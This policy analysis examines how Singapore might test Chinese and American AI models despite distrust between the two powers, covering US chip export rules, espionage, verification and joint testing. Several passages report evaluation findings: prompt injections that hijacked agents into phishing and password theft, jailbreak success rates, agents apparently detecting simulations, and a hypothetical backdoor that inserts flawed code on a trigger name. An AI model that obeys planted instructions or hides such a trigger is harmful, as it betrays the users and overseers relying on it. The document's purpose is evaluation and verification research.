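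Singapore investigated Alice Huang over possible false declarations about servers, but not for espionage. The police impounded her passport in June 2025. In February 2026 they decided they lacked enough evidence of an offence relating to the declarations, though they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They issued a stern warning, let her leave and barred her from returning, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

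A suspicious American official might think Singapore let her go too easily. The ministry puts part of the blame on the United States. It says Singapore's police needed records from Super Micro to check what companies had declared, but the company gave limited cooperation, and US authorities gave little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. The police are still investigating Megaspeed itself.

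Washington did not tell Singapore everything either. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. Singapore's ministry said it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when US officials checked the company's premises. Investigators have good reasons to keep an inquiry secret, so this does not prove that they distrusted Singapore. But the two governments evidently share less information than their many agreements might suggest. That should slightly reassure Beijing about leaks, though it does not suggest that Washington would take Singapore's word about a Chinese model.

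For a tester, espionage is a more serious worry than smuggling. A Chinese company with smuggled chips still has to train a model, while a stolen copy of an unreleased American model would already be trained. The hackers known as UNC3886 have already broken into important Singaporean systems and taken technical data. An American official who trusts Singapore's loyalty could still worry that someone might steal a copy of a model like Claude Mythos Preview from its testers.

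### The export rule of 19 November 2026

On 16 November the US government announced a new rule on AI chips, which took effect three days later. One part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Another part covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there.

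The second requirement is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. US export rules measure chip power by total processing performance (TPP). The rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data-centre access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

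Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an exception for companies with American headquarters or parents. In practice, the rule would work roughly like this:

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Singaporean company buys advanced chips for its own data centre in Singapore | Yes |
| Amazon buys the same chips for its data centre in Singapore, to serve non-Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
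| A data centre outside China buys chips to provide significant computing power to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | Yes, because Alibaba's headquarters are in China |

The rule could complicate Singapore's testing, because testers need advanced chips to run the largest open-weight models. They could rent them from an American company's data centre in Singapore, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to submit an unreleased model if it had to run on servers owned by Amazon or Microsoft. If the testers used a Singaporean-owned data centre instead, its owner would need Washington's permission to buy more chips. American officials could then slow Singapore's testing of Chinese models by delaying that permission, without mentioning the testing.

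Singapore responded by promising to cooperate. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was studying the rule and wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November Teo discussed the issue with Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, and the prime minister said Singapore could help the US check how companies there used their chips.

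On 23 November the US government moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies. The next day, the prime minister said Singapore was working with Washington on sharing information and "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

### The proposal for trusted data centres

On 1 December, two weeks after the United States listed Singapore as a diversion risk, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg said Washington was "very impressed" by Singapore's cooperation with the new rule. He said the US wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

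The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the US government can think both that companies misuse Singapore and that Singapore's government is helping to stop them. But the positions come from different parts of Washington, and Helberg was careful to speak for the State Department. The Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, also houses CAISI, the body most likely to use Singapore's test results.

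The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury secretary also leads the AI talks with China. The rule therefore reflects the views of the officials with the most say over whether Singapore could check a US-China agreement more closely than Helberg's praise does.

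Helberg hinted at what the standard might require. He said that knowing a chip's location "answers only half the question", because Washington also needs to know who can use it from abroad. Data centres would presumably have to identify their customers and their customers' owners, and let an outsider check the records. Garekar mentions no draft or timetable.

Singapore could gain a good deal of American trust if it ran the tests well. A tester with an unreleased model has to control who can access it and be able to prove afterwards that nobody else did. A trusted data centre would need much the same skills.

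Beijing would have an obvious objection, since the companies shut out would mainly be the Chinese ones that the new rule targets. Singapore could partly answer it by writing a standard for how operators identify customers, without specifying which countries' customers to refuse. Washington could then apply its own rules to American chips, and a Chinese developer could use the same standard to keep Americans away from its model. But if the standard listed China as a forbidden country, Chinese officials would find it hard to see Singapore as a neutral tester.

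### Whether helping Washington costs Singapore credibility in Beijing

China's foreign and commerce ministries reacted angrily to the new rule, but their statements criticised only the United States, not Singapore. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for the United States applying its own laws in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

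Singapore's offer to facilitate American checks does not seem to have damaged its relations with China so far. The prime minister made the offer publicly on 17 November, and his meeting with Xi Jinping and the joint mapping of AI frameworks still went ahead within a week.

Other countries in the region have helped Washington too. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO, so Beijing evidently doesn't demand that its partners refuse all such requests.

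Singapore replies that it enforces only its own laws. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The defendants in the server case are charged with fraud under Singaporean law, and the ministry says no foreign government asked for the investigation.

This is a good answer as far as the prosecution goes. Most countries punish people who lie to a supplier to get goods, and the same law could protect a Chinese company. China now has its own export controls on AI. If a buyer in Singapore lied to a Chinese developer about where a controlled model would end up, Singapore could show it was even-handed by prosecuting that buyer too.

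The answer is less convincing about the planned enforcement mechanism. Singapore can enforce its own fraud law without helping American officials carry out checks. If it shares information so that the United States can enforce American rules, it is helping with the "long-arm jurisdiction" that Beijing complains about, even if Singaporean officers never enforce those rules themselves. Singapore's leaders say openly that they also want to secure advanced chips for the country's own use, so Beijing can see that Washington has something to bargain with.

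How much this matters for testing depends on what Singapore shares. A list of companies that bought chips would reveal little about any Chinese model. Records of how much computing power Moonshot AI had rented, and when, might help American officials guess how large its next model would be. If Singapore passed on such records, Beijing would have good reason to think it might pass on test results too. Singapore could reduce that suspicion by publishing what the mechanism covers and keeping the Singapore AISI out of it. Washington might well agree, since it has so far asked for information about who uses American chips, not about how Chinese models perform in tests.

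## Which tests and safeguards could work despite distrust

The tests Singapore can run with the least permission from Beijing and Washington are the most likely to work despite distrust. Each permission gives one government another chance to refuse, and usually gives Singapore access to something the other government would like to steal.

| What Singapore would examine | Consent needed | What Singapore could learn | What could leak |
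|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | None | What the model can do at its worst, even with its safeguards removed | Attack techniques that the testers discover |
| Models behind a paid interface | An account that the company does not close | How the service treats ordinary customers, filters included | The test questions, to the company |
| Unreleased models | The company's, and probably its government's | Whether a model is dangerous before anyone can misuse it | The model's abilities and weaknesses, and perhaps its parameters |
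| Developers' records | The same, for as long as the checks last | Whether the tested model is the one the company trained and runs | Training methods, data and computing power |

For the first two, China only has to tolerate the tests. The last two require submission.

### Open-weight models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models, including two versions of R1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

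The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the largest differences were in security. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's limits, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

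A bank in Jakarta would want to know these results, but the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said they proved that "American AI dominates". CAISI's mandate uses similar language. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives CAISI's new name, says the center's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

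If Singapore repeated CAISI's jailbreak test, got the same 94% and published it without the accompanying speech, Beijing would find the result harder to dismiss. Singapore would be wise to leave out CAISI's count of how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, because someone has to decide which narratives are misleading. Chinese officials could use a dispute over that choice to discredit the security results.

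CAISI's later tests of Chinese models have been more varied. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some results were favorable to the Chinese companies. V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Many people would expect CAISI to be less favorable, so these results make its criticisms a little more believable.

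CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is also a good example for Singapore to follow. CAISI downloaded the parameters from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

Even careful testers can disagree with a developer. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. They used different benchmarks, and CAISI does not publish some of its own. It has good reason to keep them private, because a developer can raise a model's score by training it on public questions without making it more capable. CAISI also said that it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. But Chinese researchers cannot rerun a private test, so they have to take CAISI's word.

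Another Asian government, Japan's, has already published such a test. On 30 October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own assessment of GLM-5.3, which found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

The law does little to prevent testing of DeepSeek's R1. Its licence lets anyone run and modify the model, and US export rules generally do not cover technology that a company has published.

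A good test result might still not satisfy Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model could write safe code in every test and insert a flaw only when the prompt contained a particular customer's name. Testers who have the model's parameters can search for such hidden behaviour, but they cannot prove it is absent.

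### Models behind a paid interface

Some companies sell access to a model before publishing its parameters, or never publish them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the parameters by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment on 23 July, before that deadline.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. It does not say how they accessed the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once its parameters were public.

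An interface also gives the developer some control over the test. The company can read the questions, change the model overnight, close the tester's account, or switch on stricter filters if it recognises the tester. But a test through an ordinary account is the best way to find out what customers get. Singapore could buy accounts under several names and compare the answers.

Comparing Chinese and American models this way would be harder. When CAISI and UK AISI measure what American models can do, they use versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. If Singapore used an ordinary account, an American model might refuse to attack a test network that it was able to break into. Singapore could then wrongly report that a Chinese model was better at hacking, when it had only refused less often. Singapore would need to report ability and safeguards separately,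 or persuade the American companies to provide the same versions that CAISI gets.

The legal problem is mainly contractual, because companies' terms of use often forbid customers from getting around safeguards. Singapore could ask American and Chinese companies for the same written permission to do so. Chinese testers would have more trouble repeating the tests, since Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

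Beijing's view of a published result may depend on what the test measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of the ability to develop cyberattacks, while the leading American models averaged 76%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, presented this result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. A low score could therefore help China politically even if it embarrassed Moonshot commercially.

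High scores can please people too. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) celebrated GLM-5.3 for narrowly beating Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Findings about safeguards are harder to present as good news. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for Singapore to repeat their test. But this is also the kind of report Beijing would least like to see.

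### Unreleased models

The release of GLM-5.3 is also a possible precedent for how Singapore could start testing unreleased Chinese models. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, it said it would hold back the parameters for about two weeks to finish its security assessments. In the meantime, it gave selected partners early access. According to Baptista and Chen, this was apparently the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. ChinaTechNews names only Chinese testing partners, including Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin. These partners used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

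Next time, Z.ai could add the Singapore AISI to the list. A leak to Washington would harm China much less than usual, because American officials would be able to download the model two weeks later. This would count as submission, but the kind in which China risks the least. Z.ai could also fix some problems before release, although anyone who downloaded the parameters could still remove the safeguards.

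The same arrangement would not work for a model that the developer meant to keep closed. A leak would then matter for months or years, and several laws could stand in the way:

- China's State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, bars organisations from giving state secrets to foreigners without approval. Secrets can include scientific and technological matters, and officials have wide discretion over what counts.
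- Chinese rules require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. China's new AI export controls may add a licence.
- Rules from 2021 forbid anyone in China to give an undisclosed software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the maker of the software. A Chinese model that found such a flaw during a test in Singapore could put its developer in a difficult position.
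- In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. Singapore was not among the 18 allies and partners that the rule favoured. The Commerce Department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but Washington could bring back something similar.

These laws mostly give governments a way to refuse. If Beijing wanted Alibaba to submit a model, Chinese officials could probably approve the transfer. If Beijing did not, Alibaba could cite the law and decline without insulting Singapore.

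Special hardware could help make possible the double-blind tests that scientists at Singapore's 2025 meeting wanted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes using a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's material from the other. The chip can also confirm that the model it tested is the one the company runs for its customers.

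But Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. If the sealed chip came from Nvidia, Beijing would also have to trust an American company to keep a secret from the American government. CAISI may be interested in similar methods. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it.

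Even a perfectly secure chip would still show Singapore the result, so Beijing's fear of a leak would not go away.

### Developers' records

To check a US-China agreement, Singapore would need to know more than how one model performed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four parts. Someone has to confirm that:

1. the developer trained the model, and produced its output, in the way it says;
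2. the model has the properties the agreement requires, for example by testing it;
3. the developer has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres; and
4. nobody is using a hidden data centre to break the rules.

Testing covers only the second part. For the others, inspectors would need records of what the developer's chips had done and a way to check them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that would intercept data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If one method failed, another might still catch the violation.

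Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work, and China's secrecy laws would make them dangerous for Chinese staff. An engineer at Moonshot who told a Singaporean inspector about a secret model could go to prison unless Beijing had agreed to protect such disclosures. Baker and colleagues think developers could probably get around the chip and device methods until researchers make substantial progress.

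Singapore could perhaps host a data centre where inspectors rerun part of a company's training to check whether its records are accurate. Both governments would have to believe the building was secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Chinese companies would have another reason to refuse, because their records would show which chips they had used. If those included restricted Nvidia chips, a company that opened its records would give evidence to a country that is helping Washington trace such chips. Beijing would probably insist that inspectors not use the records to enforce export controls, and Washington would find that hard to accept.

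Singapore should not ask for records until the two governments have an agreement that requires them. Records would add little to a test of an open-weight model like R1, and asking for them could deter a developer willing to submit something less sensitive.

### Singapore's experience of joint testing

Singapore has led tests with other governments, though never with China. In one, the Singapore AISI and its partners tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, hold up in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

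*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. It lists none from China or the United States, although the languages included Mandarin and Cantonese.

Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Across the languages, human reviewers judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not say which model got which score, because they were mainly trying to improve their methods. Singapore has therefore practised running a joint test, but not publishing a bad result about a named company.

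Having another country repeat the tests is a safeguard that matters a good deal for China, and the exercise included a small version of it. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, but Australia separately repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, on slightly different computer set-ups. A Chinese institute could likewise repeat the tests on a Chinese model.

The participants also found that answers are hard to score. Another AI model, used as an automatic judge, disagreed with human reviewers on 11% of the Mandarin answers and 19% of the Japanese ones. A common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

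National law affected the scores too. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian rules. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada. A request that is illegal in one country may be harmless in another, so China and the United States would have to agree on whose law applied. They would find this much easier for cyberattacks than for political speech.

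A later exercise by the same group tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the tests for cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained hidden instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two agents acted safely in about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other in about 23%. Chatbots had been much safer in the earlier exercise, although the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. In a few cases an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

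Automatic judges did even worse at scoring agents. Depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks. They were generally too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. If Singapore relied on automatic scoring, a Chinese developer could reasonably complain that its model had lost marks for answering in Mandarin.

Other countries checked more of the work this time. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's scoring of the English tasks. France tried a different model and different instructions for the judge. South Korea changed a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found that it made no significant difference. Beijing would have more reason to trust a Singaporean result if Chinese testers had used checks like these to look for flaws in it.

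### Safeguards and the fears they answer

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether cooperation in different areas could spread dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together. By that reasoning, Chinese and American experts could help Singapore write the rules for a test long before either government gave the other's experts access to an unreleased model.

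| Safeguard | Fear it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the method before the test | Singapore chose the questions to suit one side | Developers may train on questions they have seen |
| Let both powers repeat the test | The scoring was careless or slanted | Both need access to the model |
| Put Chinese and American testers on one team | One side hid or misread a result | Testers remember what they see and may report it at home |
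| Limit what leaves the room | Singapore passed on methods or parameters | The result itself is valuable, and an insider may break the rules |
| Use sealed hardware | Someone copied the model | Both sides must trust the chip |

These safeguards can conflict. Publishing every question lets Chinese researchers repeat a test, but it also lets developers prepare for it. Singapore could avoid this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one word of the file changes. After the test, Singapore could release the questions, and anyone could confirm that they matched the fingerprint. Beijing could then check that Singapore had chosen the questions before seeing the results, which it cannot do with CAISI's private benchmarks.

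Mixed teams help most with public models. A Chinese tester who watched colleagues score R1 could object to an unfair mark, and R1 has few secrets left to protect. Washington would consider the same tester a security risk if the model were American and unreleased. US export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen as an export to China, even in Singapore. For closed models, the two governments might do better to agree on the method and then let Singapore's own staff run the test.

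Limits on what information can leave the testing room work best when paired with a list of what must be released. Singapore could promise to release the score, the margin of error, the software settings and a fingerprint of the model, whatever the result. It would withhold the full record of the test, because others could use the log of a successful cyberattack to repeat it. This arrangement would reassure governments that feared a cover-up or a leak.

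None of this would stop a Singaporean official from telling Washington the result. Singapore could show the results for unreleased models to very few people and keep those people out of its cyber exchanges with the United States, but Beijing would still have to trust them.

### A disputed result, step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree that a developer must add safeguards before releasing any model that can take over a simulated company network in more than 30% of attempts. UK AISI and CAISI already use such a test, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven. The rule would therefore affect the leading closed models first, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept.

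Suppose Moonshot announces a successor to Kimi K3, says it will publish the parameters in two weeks, and lets Singapore test the model first. Singapore has built 20 new networks, so that no developer can have trained on them, and has published their fingerprints. Chinese and American experts have approved the general design, and on the day of the test they draw one network at random.

The model takes over the network in four of ten attempts, which puts it above the limit. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research institute, repeats the test in Beijing and gets one in ten. Chinese officials say Singapore made a mistake, and American officials say CAICT is covering for Moonshot.

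Both may be wrong, because the gap could be luck. If the five successes had fallen at random across the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as four and one would happen about 30% of the time. The two governments have agreed that in this situation each tester makes 100 new attempts. Singapore now gets 45 successes and CAICT gets 25. If the model were equally likely to succeed in both places, a gap that large would happen less than 1% of the time, so luck is no longer a good explanation.

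The testers next compare fingerprints of the model's parameters. The fingerprints match, so Moonshot gave Singapore and CAICT the same version. The testers then compare their software and find that only Singapore's program prompts the model to keep going whenever it gives up early. Each tester reruns part of the test with the other's program and gets roughly the other's score.

The dispute is now about which program should count. Under the agreement, testers should use the highest score any of them gets by approved methods, because a criminal would also use whatever worked best. The model is therefore over the limit. China may dislike the outcome, but it can see how Singapore reached it, and the same rule applies to American models.

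The safeguards have dealt with the suspicion that Singapore chose an unfair test, scored it carelessly or examined the wrong model. But they have also created a new problem, because Moonshot might respond to a failed test by keeping the parameters private. It agreed to the test partly because everyone would soon have the model anyway. If it withholds the parameters, Singapore will know a good deal about a secret Chinese model, including how to use it most effectively for hacking. The rules on what information may leave the test room would have to cover this possibility from the start, and Moonshot should allow for failure before it submits the model.

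The same dispute over a closed Anthropic model would be harder to settle. CAICT could not run its 100 attempts in Beijing, so its staff would have to run them in Singapore, on machines that Anthropic considered secure, and Washington would have to approve their access.
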